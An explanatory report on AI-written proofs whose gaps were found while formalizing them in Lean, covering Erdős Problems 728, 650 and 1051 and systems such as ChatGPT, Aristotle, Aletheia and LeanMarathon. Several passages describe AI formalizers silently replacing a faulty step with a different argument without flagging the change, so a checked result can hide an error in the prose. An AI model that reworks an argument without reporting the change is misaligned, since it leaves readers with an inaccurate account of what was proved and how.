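# AI-written proofs whose gaps were found during Lean formalization

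## What Lean checks, and what counts as a case

Mathematicians usually write informal proofs, which mix prose with formulas and are meant for other mathematicians to read and judge. A formal proof is written in a programming language, with every step explicit, so that a computer can check it. The most widely used language of this kind is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. Formalization means writing a statement and its proof in Lean so that the computer accepts them.

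AI systems now write informal proofs, including some for problems that had been open for decades. People relied on a number of these proofs before someone formalized the argument and found that a step was missing or false. Most of the known cases date from 2026. Judging them requires knowing how a human reader and Lean each check a proof, because the two checks fail in different places.

### How people check a written proof

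Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, drew on 95 interviews, 87 of them with editors of mathematics journals, and found that referees seldom read a paper line by line. They check the key places in an argument and anything that looks suspicious. They rarely find a plain mistake. More often they reach a passage they can't follow and ask the author about it, and the author can usually fill in the details.

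Line Andersen found much the same in interviews with seven mathematicians, which D'Alessandro quotes at length in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*. Referees ask whether each intermediate result seems reasonable and whether tools of the type used could plausibly prove it. If so, they usually move on, and they save close reading for the parts that surprise them. Some readers trust other mathematicians who have read the proof. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, list this as one of three general strategies, along with reading line by line and reading in modules.

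These habits probably don't carry over well to text from a language model. Editors told Greiffenhagen that referees also weigh an author's track record in the area, but a model's record on other problems is a poor guide to how it will do on the next one. A method that starts from plausibility will also work least well when a model's wrong arguments look as plausible as its right ones.

### How Lean checks a formal one

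The claim that n ≤ n² for every natural number n, including 0, has a one-line informal proof: n is at least 1, so multiplying both sides by n gives n² ≥ n. The proof leaves out the case n = 0, but most readers would accept it.

In Lean the author first declares that n belongs to ℕ, Lean's natural numbers, which start at 0. The claim then becomes a goal, a formula that Lean displays until the author has proved it. Lean has a ready-made lemma for the multiplication step, but the lemma requires 0 < n, and nothing in the statement supplies that. So the author splits the problem into the cases n = 0 and 0 < n. The lemma closes the case 0 < n, and this stays on the screen:

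```
n : ℕ
h : n = 0
⊢ n ≤ n * n
```

The lines above the symbol ⊢ list what the author may assume, and the formula after it is the goal still to be proved. Proving it takes seconds, since 0 ≤ 0 · 0, but Lean does not accept the theorem until the author does so, whereas a reader can overlook the case.

An author can type the keyword `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean records the gap and lets the work continue. According to Lean's reference manual, the editor shows its blue double check mark beside a theorem even when an earlier lemma it depends on still contains a `sorry`. A separate command lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, including the one that each `sorry` introduces. A finished proof should rely on none beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

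The commands that close goals can be elaborate programs with bugs of their own. Lean's documentation explains that these bugs don't threaten the soundness of the whole system, because each command has to produce a fully explicit derivation, which a small program called the kernel then checks. That check doesn't cover bugs in the code that manages the kernel's records, so Lean's manual recommends a separate tool that runs the stored proofs through the kernel again. The kernel can have bugs too, which is one reason programmers have written several independent versions of it. In July 2026 the developers of Lean (2026) fixed a bug that let a malicious program push through a proof of anything. Mathematicians now rely heavily on these programs. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, he supplied roughly 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional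 paper, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The nonprofit that develops Lean ran the checker on the code and declared full confidence in it the next day.

Most formal proofs in Lean draw on mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that volunteers have formalized. It has more than a million lines, by the Lean project's count. If mathlib lacks the background for a proof, the formalizer has to build it first or assume it as an extra axiom.

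### The right proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks the proof of whatever statement it is given, so a person has to check that the statement is the one the mathematician meant.

Lean can accept a valid proof of a mistranslated statement. This happened in January 2026, in a project on the prime number theorem that Terence Tao was helping to run. One inequality contained the term n^(3/2), but in the Lean version, which GitHub's coding assistant had drafted, 3/2 was a division of natural numbers. That division discards the remainder, so the term meant n^1. AlphaProof, a proof-finding system from Google DeepMind, proved the inequality very quickly, but the proof was useless because the inequality was the wrong one. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, Tao (2026) blamed his own hasty review and remarked that an AI tool may not detect when a lemma is suspiciously easy. He expected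 the error to surface later, when somebody tried to use the lemma. A mistranslated final theorem would not be caught this way, because no later step uses it.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. Contributors have fixed 291 statements in it that did not express the intended mathematics. In at least 83% of those cases, the original wording was accurate and explicit, and the error came from translating it into Lean.

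Mistranslation can also make a sound theorem look false. *Maestro* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that write Lean proofs and lists 22 benchmark statements that the system refuted. One came from a Putnam competition problem about the value f(1/2), but the Lean version had "f 1/2", which means f(1) divided by 2. Most of the 22 had errors in the formal version, but one, from the research-paper benchmark, was already wrong in the source paper. A refutation in Lean is therefore a reason to check the translation before doubting the mathematics.

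The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who believe they have a verified proof, requires a Lean expert to confirm the statement unless mathlib already contains it. Confirming a statement is easier for a famous conjecture than for an obscure lemma in a preprint. In Rute's discussion thread *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), Timothy Chow said that an average referee will find it very hard to make sure that a Lean theorem matches the one in a preprint.

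### When an AI system does the translating

Formalizing a proof by hand can take months or years. In autoformalization, an AI system does most or all of the work. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), this began to work in earnest only in 2026. In one early success, Gauss, a system from the start-up Math, Inc., turned a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions into around 120,000 lines of Lean with no other input, as reported in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*.

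*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that are both called formalization. In the first, the theorem is already stated in Lean, and the AI system has to produce any proof that the kernel accepts, using the informal proof as a guide. In the second, the system has to translate the whole text, including every definition and every step of the argument, without changing its meaning. Success at the first task, which is easier, establishes the theorem but not the correctness of the informal proof, because the system may have departed from it. This is a problem for anyone looking for errors in AI-written proofs, since the tool most likely to encounter an error may also conceal it.

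### Four kinds of defect

The mildest kind of gap is a routine argument that an author leaves out on purpose. D'Alessandro calls such gaps benign because it is clear what is missing and a knowledgeable reader needs little creativity to supply it. In Lean, each one becomes an open goal that somebody has to close, so even an excellent paper produces many of them. An open goal alone is therefore not evidence against a proof.

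A gap in the stricter sense is a step that the written argument doesn't justify, so the formalizer can't use the text to close the goal. The step may well be true. The short proof above would have had a trivial gap if it had begun "suppose n ≥ 1" and never dealt with n = 0. Whether an omission is routine or a gap depends on the reader, and Greiffenhagen found that referees and authors disagreed about this. It helps to use D'Alessandro's wording, in which an error is substantive if its fix would not be routine and immediately obvious to a typical expert.

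A false step is a statement that has a counterexample. For example, "n is at least 1" fails when n = 0, although the theorem is true. Tao found a more serious false step while formalizing one of his own papers. The argument used the expression ½ log((n−1)/(n−k−1)), which is undefined when n = 3 and k = 2 because the denominator is zero. Tao (2023) reported that only small values of n caused trouble and that he could treat them directly, though with worse constants. The revised version of Tao's *A Maclaurin type inequality* (2023) credits the formalization with some of its corrections.

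A theorem can still be true when a step in its proof is false. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an AI pipeline that formalized a published proof by Pham and found explicit counterexamples to one of the proof's lemmas as stated. A later bound depended on that lemma. The pipeline had no correct proof of the bound and entered it as an axiom, which leaves open whether the bound is true.

The most serious defect is a false theorem, which no one can prove without changing its statement. Often the statement lacks a hypothesis. For example, x ≤ x² fails for the real number x = ½, so the theorem needs a condition such as x ≥ 1. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) reports that its developers ran their pipeline on a statistics paper they had written and found that five of the seven results did not hold as printed. One result gave a formula for the effect of a treatment when unobserved noise takes extreme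 values. In the pipeline's counterexample, the outcome under treatment grows with the noise for the half of the population that gets the treatment, and stays close to 1 for everyone else. The formula uses only the treated half and gives 3/2, but the true value is 3/4. The developers kept the formula and added the conditions that its proof had used without stating, including a stronger assumption about who receives the treatment.

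Sometimes no person sees an open goal, because the AI system changes the argument while producing the finished proof. Bastounis and colleagues tested this with a toy example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a deliberately wrong proof, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to put the argument into Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The only trace of the error was the difference between the two texts. The same thing can happen in research. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples*, van Doorn, Li and Tang (2026) found that the AI system Aristotle had replaced a faulty construction in ChatGPT's proof for Erdős Problem 650.

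### Which episodes count

An episode counts as a case if an AI system wrote the faulty passage, someone had relied on the proof or reviewed it before the defect was found, and formalization revealed the defect.

Tao's logarithm error fails the test of authorship because he made it himself. Broken drafts that a model writes and discards fail the test of reliance because they misled nobody. If a reader finds the gap and Lean only confirms it afterwards, the gap wasn't discovered through formalization. This last test is sometimes hard to apply. An AI reviewer found the error in the statistics formula above while checking the paper in ordinary language, before any Lean existed. It seems reasonable to count errors found while someone prepares a text for Lean, or compares it with the finished Lean proof, because otherwise nobody might have read it that closely.

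Reliance comes in degrees, and a rough scale has four levels:

1. The author used it: the person who obtained the proof from the AI system posted it or built on it, with no known check by anyone else.
2. AI reviewers passed it: one or more AI systems examined the proof and reported no serious error.
3. A specialist read it and missed it: somebody who knows the field went through the argument and did not notice the defect.
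4. It appeared in a paper by specialists: people who work in the field put their names to the argument and released it.

The levels are ordered by how close a proof had come to being accepted, which is only loosely related to how carefully anyone had read it. Referees' descriptions of their habits in interviews suggest that a faulty passage in a specialists' paper may have had less scrutiny than one that a single specialist worked through on request. Often the only evidence of who read what is the word of the people involved. A proof that fits more than one level is counted at the highest.

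## Two Erdős problems: ChatGPT proofs repaired by Aristotle

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website. He added a comment function in August 2025, and the site became a forum where professors, students and hobbyists post proofs and check them for mistakes, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

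In early 2026, somebody obtained an informal proof for each of Problems 728 and 650 on this site from a version of ChatGPT and gave it to Aristotle, which the company Harmonic built to produce Lean proofs. Both informal proofs contained errors, which Aristotle corrected in producing complete formal proofs.

### How Aristotle uses an informal proof

Aristotle can start from only a theorem stated in Lean. As the Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) describes, a language model writes an informal proof of the theorem and then reorganizes it as a chain of lemmas, each with a very short proof. The model translates the statements of these lemmas into Lean. If Lean reports an error in a statement, the model uses the error message to correct the statement.

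A search program then tries to prove the lemmas, followed by the theorem. It works on one goal at a time, and a language model proposes the next piece of Lean code. The model's prompt contains the goal, the steps taken so far and any informal proof, which the search doesn't have to follow. The program can also try to prove the negation of a goal, which can reveal that a lemma is false.

If the search fails to prove the theorem, the language model gets its list of lemmas back, with each one marked as proved or unproved. It keeps the proved lemmas and adds new ones. It is instructed to consider whether the search failed because the strategy is unworkable or because the steps are too large. After a few rounds, the argument can differ considerably from the prose version it started from.

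The Harmonic Team give an example from a 2025 olympiad problem about infinite sequences of positive integers. Aristotle drafted a proof involving a sequence in which some term is smaller than the one before it. The draft incorrectly described this sequence as strictly decreasing and then stated that it must eventually become constant. A sequence that falls once may rise again, and a strictly decreasing sequence can't become constant. Aristotle's finished Lean proof kept the draft's main ideas but corrected this error and some related ones. Nobody had relied on the draft, so it isn't a case in the sense used here, but it shows that Aristotle repairs faulty proofs as part of its normal operation.

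A user can supply the informal proof instead, as an employee of Harmonic explained in cod1r's *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, a discussion thread on Hacker News. The employee wrote that Aristotle has a good chance of translating a correct English proof into Lean, and that a successful translation is "a strong vote of confidence" in the English proof. A successful translation is weaker evidence than this suggests, because a system that repairs faulty proofs will also translate some proofs that were wrong as written.

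### Problem 728

Problem 728 is to determine when a!·b! divides n!·k!, where k = a + b − n, and in particular how large k can be. Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. In the website's original wording, a and b had to be at least some small fixed fraction of n, and k had to be larger than a constant times log n.

This wording allows solutions that can't have been intended. If b = n, then k = a, so a!·b! and n!·k! are equal and the divisibility condition always holds. Tao wrote that Erdős had misformulated the problem and that the website's community had worked out a version in the intended spirit only in the previous few months.

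*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) gives the main dates. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, had been trying AI models on Erdős problems with his friend Liam Price, and on 4 January 2026 he announced a proof. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an informal argument, and Aristotle had produced a Lean proof based on it. It wasn't clear that the proof settled the question Erdős had meant. Forum participants discussed the wording and decided to treat the proof as a partial result.

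On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle the version the forum had now agreed on, and the model replied that it could. Barreto ran Aristotle on the new response, and on 6 January he had a formal proof.

The theorem now applies to any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and ½. For each choice, infinitely many triples a, b, n satisfy the divisibility condition, with a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n and k between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. The upper limit on a and b rules out b = n.

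The Lean version quoted in cod1r's thread differs from the prose statement in two ways that need checking. It requires only one triple for each pair of constants, while the prose requires infinitely many. One is enough because the window from C₁ to C₂ contains infinitely many smaller windows that don't overlap, and each supplies its own triple. The Lean version also writes k as a + b − n in the natural numbers, where Lean replaces a negative answer with 0. This does no harm here because another condition in the statement forces a + b to be larger than n.

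The proof in Sothanaphan's write-up takes n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The condition is then that the binomial coefficient (m + k) choose k divides 2m choose m. This holds for m = 5 and k = 2, because 7 choose 2 is 21 and 10 choose 5 is 252, which is 12 × 21. It fails for m = 4 and k = 2, because 6 choose 2 is 15, which doesn't divide 8 choose 4, or 70.

The prime 3 causes the failure. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times that a prime p divides 2m choose m equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. In base 3, 4 is written 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 without a carry, so 70 has no factor of 3. But 5 is written 12, and adding it to itself takes two carries, so 252 is divisible by 9.

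So the proof needs an m that produces enough carries in many bases at once. Primes above 2k need no special treatment. For each smaller prime p, the proof counts two kinds of unsuitable m between some large number M and 2M. In one kind, too few of m's base-p digits are large enough to force a carry. In the other, one of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of p. The unsuitable values for all these primes together don't fill the range, so at least one suitable m remains.

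This style of argument is familiar in the area. A forum participant looked for an earlier solution and found none, but on 11 January Carl Pomerance replied that a similar result should follow from modifying his closely related work published in 2015. He then wrote up the extension as a note.

The errors in GPT-5.2 Pro's argument are harder to establish. The Decoder's report on Tao's remarks, *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, mentions some minor errors that Aristotle fixed automatically, but neither The Decoder nor Sothanaphan identifies them. It is also unclear which version of the argument contained them, because The Decoder dates the proof of the sharpened problem to 4 January, while in Sothanaphan's account there was only a partial result on that date.

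The published proof probably doesn't show any errors that were in the original prose either, because it describes a version that Aristotle had rewritten twice. On 6 January Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again, this time on its own Lean proof, to obtain a simpler one. Sothanaphan, a software engineer and one of the forum's most active members, worked with ChatGPT to turn the simplified version into prose, then checked and rewrote the result.

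Problem 728 is a weak case for this reason and also because there is no sign that anyone had relied on the prose proof alone. Barreto announced a result only when there was a Lean proof to go with it. An AI reviewer may have approved the prose proof. According to Quanta Magazine, Price generally gave a chatbot's solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until the solution looked workable. It is unclear whether he did so for 728.

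### Problem 650: pairing numbers with their multiples

Problem 650 is better documented, because the people who obtained the proof later worked out what had been wrong with it. Van Doorn and colleagues published the result in March 2026, after GPT-5.4 Pro had proposed the strategy and written a first draft.

The quantity f(m) concerns a set of m different positive integers, the largest of which is L, and an open interval of length 2L. Each member of the set may be paired with one of its multiples in the interval, but no two members may use the same multiple. The value of f(m) is the largest number of pairs that can be guaranteed for every such set and interval.

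Erdős and Surányi proved in 1959 that f(m) is at least √m. Erdős and Selfridge later showed that it is at most 2√m, rounded up slightly when m isn't a perfect square. For a set of 100 numbers, this put the answer somewhere between 10 and 20. The new theorem gives the exact value for every m:

f(m) = min(m, ⌈2√m⌉)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. So f(100) = 20, and in sets of one, two or three numbers, every member gets a partner.

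To show that f(100) can't exceed 20, the proof builds a bad set, which is easiest to picture as a grid of 10 rows and 10 columns. The number in row i and column j is M + i + jD, where D is the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to 100 and M is a carefully chosen, much larger number. There is then an integer x₀ that leaves remainder i when divided by any number in row i. Therefore x₀ − i is a multiple of everything in that row. The next multiple of the number in row i and column j is

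(x₀ − i) + (M + i + jD) = x₀ + M + jD.

Because i cancels, all the numbers in column j share this multiple. The proof places the interval so that it contains no other multiples of the 100 numbers. That leaves 10 row multiples and 10 column multiples, so there are at most 20 pairs. The proof uses grids of other shapes for other values of m.

### Why the lower bound needs an injective map

The other half of the theorem says that 2√m pairs are always possible if 2√m is at most m. A generalization of Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about pairings, reduces this to showing that every group S of members has at least 2√|S| different multiples in the interval, where |S| is the size of the group.

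The proof cuts the interval in half. Suppose the group S has p multiples in the first half and q in the second. The aim is to assign each member a an ordered pair, φ(a), made up of one multiple of a from each half. There are only p × q possible pairs, so if φ is injective, meaning that it never assigns the same pair to two members, p × q is at least |S|, the number of members. It follows that p + q is at least 2√|S|. With 100 members, for instance, p × q must be at least 100, and p + q is smallest when both are 10.

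If φ isn't injective, the count breaks down, because 100 members might share 50 pairs.

Usually the choice is easy. Let u be the largest multiple of a in the first half, and let φ(a) = (u, u + a). The two numbers differ by a, so different members have different pairs.

The easy choice fails when the interval starts at a multiple of L. The endpoints x and x + 2L and the midpoint x + L are then all multiples of L, but the interval excludes its endpoints, so it contains only the midpoint. Van Doorn and colleagues call this midpoint b₀ and treat the situation separately, as Case 2. They pair L with b₀, remove both, and look for an injective φ on the remaining members.

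Every other member that divides b₀ now needs a new pair, because its largest multiple in the first half was b₀, which is no longer available. The new pair must differ from every other member's pair.

### The collision and Aristotle's replacement

The φ that ChatGPT's draft used for Case 2 was not injective. Van Doorn and colleagues don't print the formula, but one natural rule that fails in the same way steps once in each direction from the midpoint, so that a divisor a of b₀ gets (b₀ − a, b₀ + a). ChatGPT's rule may have been different.

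Take the set {1, 2, 3} and let the interval run from 0 to 6. Then L = 3, the midpoint b₀ is 3, and the whole numbers in the interval are 1 to 5. The proof pairs 3 with itself and removes it from both sides. Two members remain:

- The number 2 doesn't divide 3, so the easy choice still works. Its largest multiple in the first half is 2, and it gets the pair (2, 4).
- The number 1 does divide 3. One step in each direction from 3 gives (2, 4), which already belongs to 2.

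Aristotle's rule takes two steps instead of one here, and 1 gets the pair (1, 5).

Two steps aren't right for every divisor, since they can lead out of the interval or cause a new collision. To see when they help, suppose that a divides b₀ and takes single steps. Its pair (b₀ − a, b₀ + a) can collide only with the pair of the member 2a, and only if the numbers in it are consecutive multiples of 2a. That requires 2a to be smaller than L, because L has gone. It also requires that 2a doesn't divide b₀. A divisor that meets both conditions may be called risky, and the other divisors safe, though these are not the paper's terms. Aristotle's φ then works as follows:

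- A member a that doesn't divide b₀ keeps the easy choice, (u, u + a).
- A risky divisor a gets (b₀ − 2a, b₀ + 2a).
- A safe divisor a gets (b₀ − a, b₀ + a).

The set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, with the interval from 0 to 12, contains all three. Here L and b₀ are both 6, and the proof removes 6 first.

| Member | Relation to b₀ = 6 | Single steps for all divisors | Aristotle's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe divisor, since 2 divides 6 | (5, 7) | (5, 7) |
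| 2 | risky divisor, since 4 is below 6 and doesn't divide it | (4, 8) | (2, 10) |
| 3 | safe divisor, since 2 × 3 isn't below 6 | (3, 9) | (3, 9) |
| 4 | doesn't divide 6 | (4, 8) | (4, 8) |
| 5 | doesn't divide 6 | (5, 10) | (5, 10) |

With single steps, 2 and 4 collide at (4, 8). With Aristotle's rule all five pairs are different.

The general proof that this φ is injective is short. The gap between the two numbers in a pair is a for a non-divisor, 4a for a risky divisor and 2a for a safe one. Two members of the same kind therefore can't collide, because the gap gives away which member it is. For members of different kinds there are three possibilities to exclude:

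- Suppose a risky divisor r collides with a non-divisor. The gap shows that the non-divisor is 4r. Then b₀ − 2r is a multiple of 4r, so b₀ is a multiple of 2r. But 2r doesn't divide b₀ if r is risky.
- Suppose a safe divisor s collides with a non-divisor, which must then be 2s. Since 2s is still in the set, it is smaller than L. It doesn't divide b₀ either, and these are the two conditions that would have made s risky.
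- Suppose a risky divisor r collides with a safe divisor s. Equal gaps mean that s = 2r. Since s divides b₀, so does 2r, which again contradicts the choice of r.

With the faulty rule's single steps, a pair can belong to at most two members, so the count gives p × q ≥ |S|/2 instead of p × q ≥ |S|. The guaranteed number of pairs drops from about 2√m to about 1.4√m, which would still have improved on the 1959 bound but left the exact value open. If ChatGPT's rule was like this one, its draft had a sound strategy and proved a worthwhile partial result, but not the theorem it claimed.

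Van Doorn and colleagues call the defect a gap, but in this report's terms it is a false step, because the draft asserted that a particular φ was injective and it wasn't. The theorem itself didn't change. The repair takes only a few lines, though finding it requires noticing which divisors can collide. A specialist could probably have found it without much trouble, but none had to.

### A repair found after the formalization

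Unusually, the error in ChatGPT's draft was found after the Lean file was already complete, with 1,116 lines and 42 lemmas. Closer inspection of the draft showed that its φ was not injective. Van Doorn and colleagues were worried, and also confused because Lean had accepted a proof of the theorem. They had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary language to discover that Aristotle had used a different φ.

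The published paper uses Aristotle's φ. People wrote the final text, cutting the original proofs to about half their length.

The three of them could easily have missed the substitution. If they had published ChatGPT's draft with a note that Lean had verified the theorem, the note would have been true but the proof would have been wrong. According to the paper's introduction, ChatGPT's draft left a gap and Aristotle then supplied the missing details, so a reader could easily suppose that they knew about the gap when they turned to Aristotle. The paper describes the late discovery in its final section.

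The paper doesn't say what prompted the closer inspection or which of its three authors noticed the problem with φ. Van Doorn, who nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics about a decade ago and now works for a customer-service company, told Quanta Magazine that when a language model gives him an idea, he tries to understand it, then simplifies and generalizes it. That requires reconstructing each step, which may be how the problem came to light, but this is a guess.

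This makes Problem 650 a borderline case of discovery through formalization. A person seems to have found the error by reading the prose, although the Lean file already contained a repair that no one had read. It still seems fair to count it, since Aristotle had replaced the faulty φ before anyone knew it was faulty, and the authors understood the repair only by studying the Lean proof.

This case ranks lowest on the scale of reliance. The authors had built on ChatGPT's draft by giving it to Aristotle, and the draft is public, but the paper doesn't record whether anyone had read Case 2 closely before the formalization or how long the formalization took. The evidence is much better for the mathematics than for the history, because anyone can check that Aristotle's φ is injective, but we have only the authors' word that the error was found late. They had no obvious reason to invent this, since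 it shows that they missed an error in a proof they were using.

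## A gap in a specialists' paper on an Erdős–Graham problem

In January 2026 Kevin Barreto, who had obtained the proof for Problem 728, and four other mathematicians released a paper that extended an AI system's solution to Problem 1051 on the Erdős site. Later that year an autoformalization system called LeanMarathon found a gap in the proof of the paper's main theorem. The proof had come closer to acceptance than the ChatGPT drafts for Problems 728 and 650, because specialists had written it up and put their names on it. It is less certain than with those drafts that an AI system caused the gap.

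### Problem 1051 and Aletheia's solution

Erdős and Ronald Graham published the problem in 1980. It concerns sums of the form

1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …

where a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are positive integers in increasing order. For the sequence 1, 2, 3, … the sum is exactly 1. For 4, 16, 256, …, where each number is the square of the one before, it is irrational. Written in binary, this second sum has a 1 in places 6, 12, 24, 48 and so on and a 0 everywhere else, and the digits of a fraction would eventually repeat.

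Erdős and Graham asked whether the sum is always irrational when aₙ grows this fast. They required that, for some number c greater than 1, aₙ be at least c^(2ⁿ) from some point on. Such growth is called double-exponential because the exponent, 2ⁿ, grows exponentially.

The solution came from Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language, and one of its components checks them in ordinary language too. DeepMind ran it for a week in December 2025 on the 700 Erdős problems that the site then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that people graded 200 candidate answers, and only 13, including the one to Problem 1051, settled the question Erdős had meant. They tentatively describe the solution to Problem 1051 as an early example of an AI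 system solving a slightly non-trivial open Erdős problem on its own.

Aletheia assumes that the sum is a fraction p/q and derives a contradiction. It multiplies the tail of the sum, starting at 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁), by the product a₁a₂…aₙ. This product clears the denominators of all the earlier terms. The result is therefore a positive fraction whose denominator divides q, so it is at least 1/q.

Aletheia showed that this forces the sequence to grow roughly like L^(2ⁿ) for some fixed L, and the growth condition makes L greater than 1. The product of the first n terms is then roughly L^(2·2ⁿ), because 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ is just under 2·2ⁿ. The tail is roughly 1/L^(3·2ⁿ), because its first term is 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) and 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ⁺¹ = 3·2ⁿ. The product times the tail is therefore about 1/L^(2ⁿ), which eventually drops below 1/q.

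Feng and colleagues note one minor error in the original output, which used strict inequalities in a lemma where only "less than or equal to" is correct. The lemma compares 1/(aₖaₖ₊₁) with 1/aₖ − 1/aₖ₊₁, and these are equal when aₖ and aₖ₊₁ differ by 1, as in 1/6 = 1/2 − 1/3. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on the strict inequalities. Barreto formalized the solution in Lean, but Feng and colleagues don't say whether the error was found that way, so there is too little evidence to count it as a case for this report.

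### The generalization

Aletheia's estimates had room to spare, which suggested that slower growth would be enough. Barreto, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Irrationality of rapidly converging series*, replaced the 2 in the growth condition with the golden ratio φ, which is about 1.618. In its simplest form, their theorem makes the sum irrational if two conditions hold:

- The values aₙ^(1/φⁿ) are unbounded.
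- For some τ > 0, aₙaₙ₊₁ is always at least n^(1+τ).

They also showed that the first condition is close to the best possible. For every C greater than 1, there is an increasing sequence for which aₙ^(1/φⁿ) approaches C and the sum is still rational.

The paper's general theorem covers longer products, with terms raised to various powers, and replaces φ with another number. The gap is in the proof of this general theorem, but it looks the same in the simple form.

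The first condition requires the values to be unbounded, which is weaker than requiring them to tend to infinity. A sequence may therefore grow slowly for long stretches, as long as it later grows fast enough to make up for it. These sequences need a separate argument, and the gap is in that argument.

### How LeanMarathon formalized the paper

In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave their system the paper's source text and a separate file stating the four theorems it had to prove. All the system's agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without web access.

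The first agent reads the paper and breaks the argument into lemmas. It writes them into a Lean file called the blueprint, which gives each lemma a formal statement, the same statement in prose, a prose proof and a `sorry` in place of the Lean proof. A second agent compares the main theorems in the blueprint with those Zhang and colleagues supplied, so that the system doesn't spend hours proving the wrong statements.

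Agents called workers then prove the lemmas, many of them in parallel. Each worker gets one lemma whose prerequisites are already proved. It first checks that the formal statement matches the prose and gives later lemmas what they need. It then looks for a counterexample among small or extreme cases before attempting a Lean proof. A worker can add helper lemmas, but the software prevents it from changing the statement it is trying to prove. If it finds a concrete defect, it files a report, called an issue. It can't file one just because a proof is long or difficult.

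An agent called the refiner reads the issues alongside the paper and determines whether the blueprint has diverged from the paper or the paper itself has a gap. It then rewrites the affected lemmas and leaves them for new workers.

This arrangement makes it harder for a repair to go unnoticed. Aristotle's replacement of the faulty map in Problem 650 appeared only in the Lean code. A LeanMarathon worker could do the same inside the proof of a single lemma, and since workers don't see the paper, they couldn't detect the departure from it. If the lemma's statement is wrong, however, the worker has to file an issue. Whether an error is reported therefore depends partly on how the first agent divided up the argument.

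The run lasted about three days, took 19 rounds and used 58 workers and 7 refiners. It produced 8,513 lines of Lean with 111 lemmas and theorems, no `sorry` and no extra axioms. The agents worked for about 21½ hours in total. The longest chain of work that they had to do in sequence took 11 hours and 38 minutes, not counting waits for automatic checks. Zhang and colleagues put the cost at $257 at OpenAI's list prices.

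Workers' reports led to 16 issues, eight about the central proposition of the irrationality proof and eight about a lemma used for the sequences with fractional sums. No other part of the paper delayed the run.

Aristotle had trouble with the same two results. Zhang and colleagues gave it the same material, and after working for 40 hours it returned 751 lines with a `sorry` in place of each proof. It reported that the two results were too deep for it to automate. This output could not show that one of the written proofs had a gap, because a `sorry` looks the same whether the written proof is flawed or the missing one is just hard.

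### The unjustified step

The proposition has to show that the product of the first terms, multiplied by the tail, gets arbitrarily close to 0. As in Aletheia's proof, this can't happen if the sum is rational.

The two factors balance at the golden ratio. If aₙ were exactly e^(μφⁿ) for some constant μ, then a₁a₂…aₙ and aₙaₙ₊₁ would agree up to a constant factor, because φ + φ² + … + φⁿ and φⁿ + φⁿ⁺¹ differ only by φ². The proof therefore uses places where the sequence jumps slightly ahead of this pattern. Let μₙ = (log aₙ)/φⁿ. A position r is a peak if μᵣ₊₁ exceeds every earlier value by a factor of more than 1 + 1/r². The first condition of the theorem guarantees infinitely many peaks.

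At a peak the first term of the tail is small enough, but the later terms have to shrink quickly too. Call a term slow if aₙ is less than eⁿ. (This is not the paper's word.) The proof then has three cases:

- **Case A:** infinitely often, the sequence jumps so far that the tail is negligible at once.
- **Case B:** no term is slow, so the tail shrinks quickly and any late peak will do.
- **Case C:** from some point on there are no jumps as large as in Case A, and infinitely many terms are slow.

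In Case C, the proof picks a late peak r and goes back to the last slow term before it, at position p. No term between p and r + 1 is supposed to be slow, so the method of Case B works there.

Barreto and colleagues define p as the largest position *below* r with a slow term. They conclude that aₙ is at least eⁿ for every n from p + 1 to r + 1. The definition of p guarantees this up to r − 1, and the peak guarantees it at r + 1, because aᵣ₊₁ is enormous. But they give no reason why it holds at r.

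For example, suppose r is 20 and the last two slow terms are at positions 12 and 20. Position 20 isn't below 20, so p is 12. The paper then asserts that no term from 13 to 21 is slow, but term 20 is.

A worker reported the step as unjustified. The refiner repaired it by allowing p to equal r, which makes p equal to 20 in the example. The stretch then contains only position 21, where the claim is true. The rest of the proof needs a long stretch, but the paper's next few lines already show that p is far below r when r is large, and that argument still works with the new definition.

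The theorem survived without any change to its statement. LeanMarathon went on to prove it, along with the other three targets.

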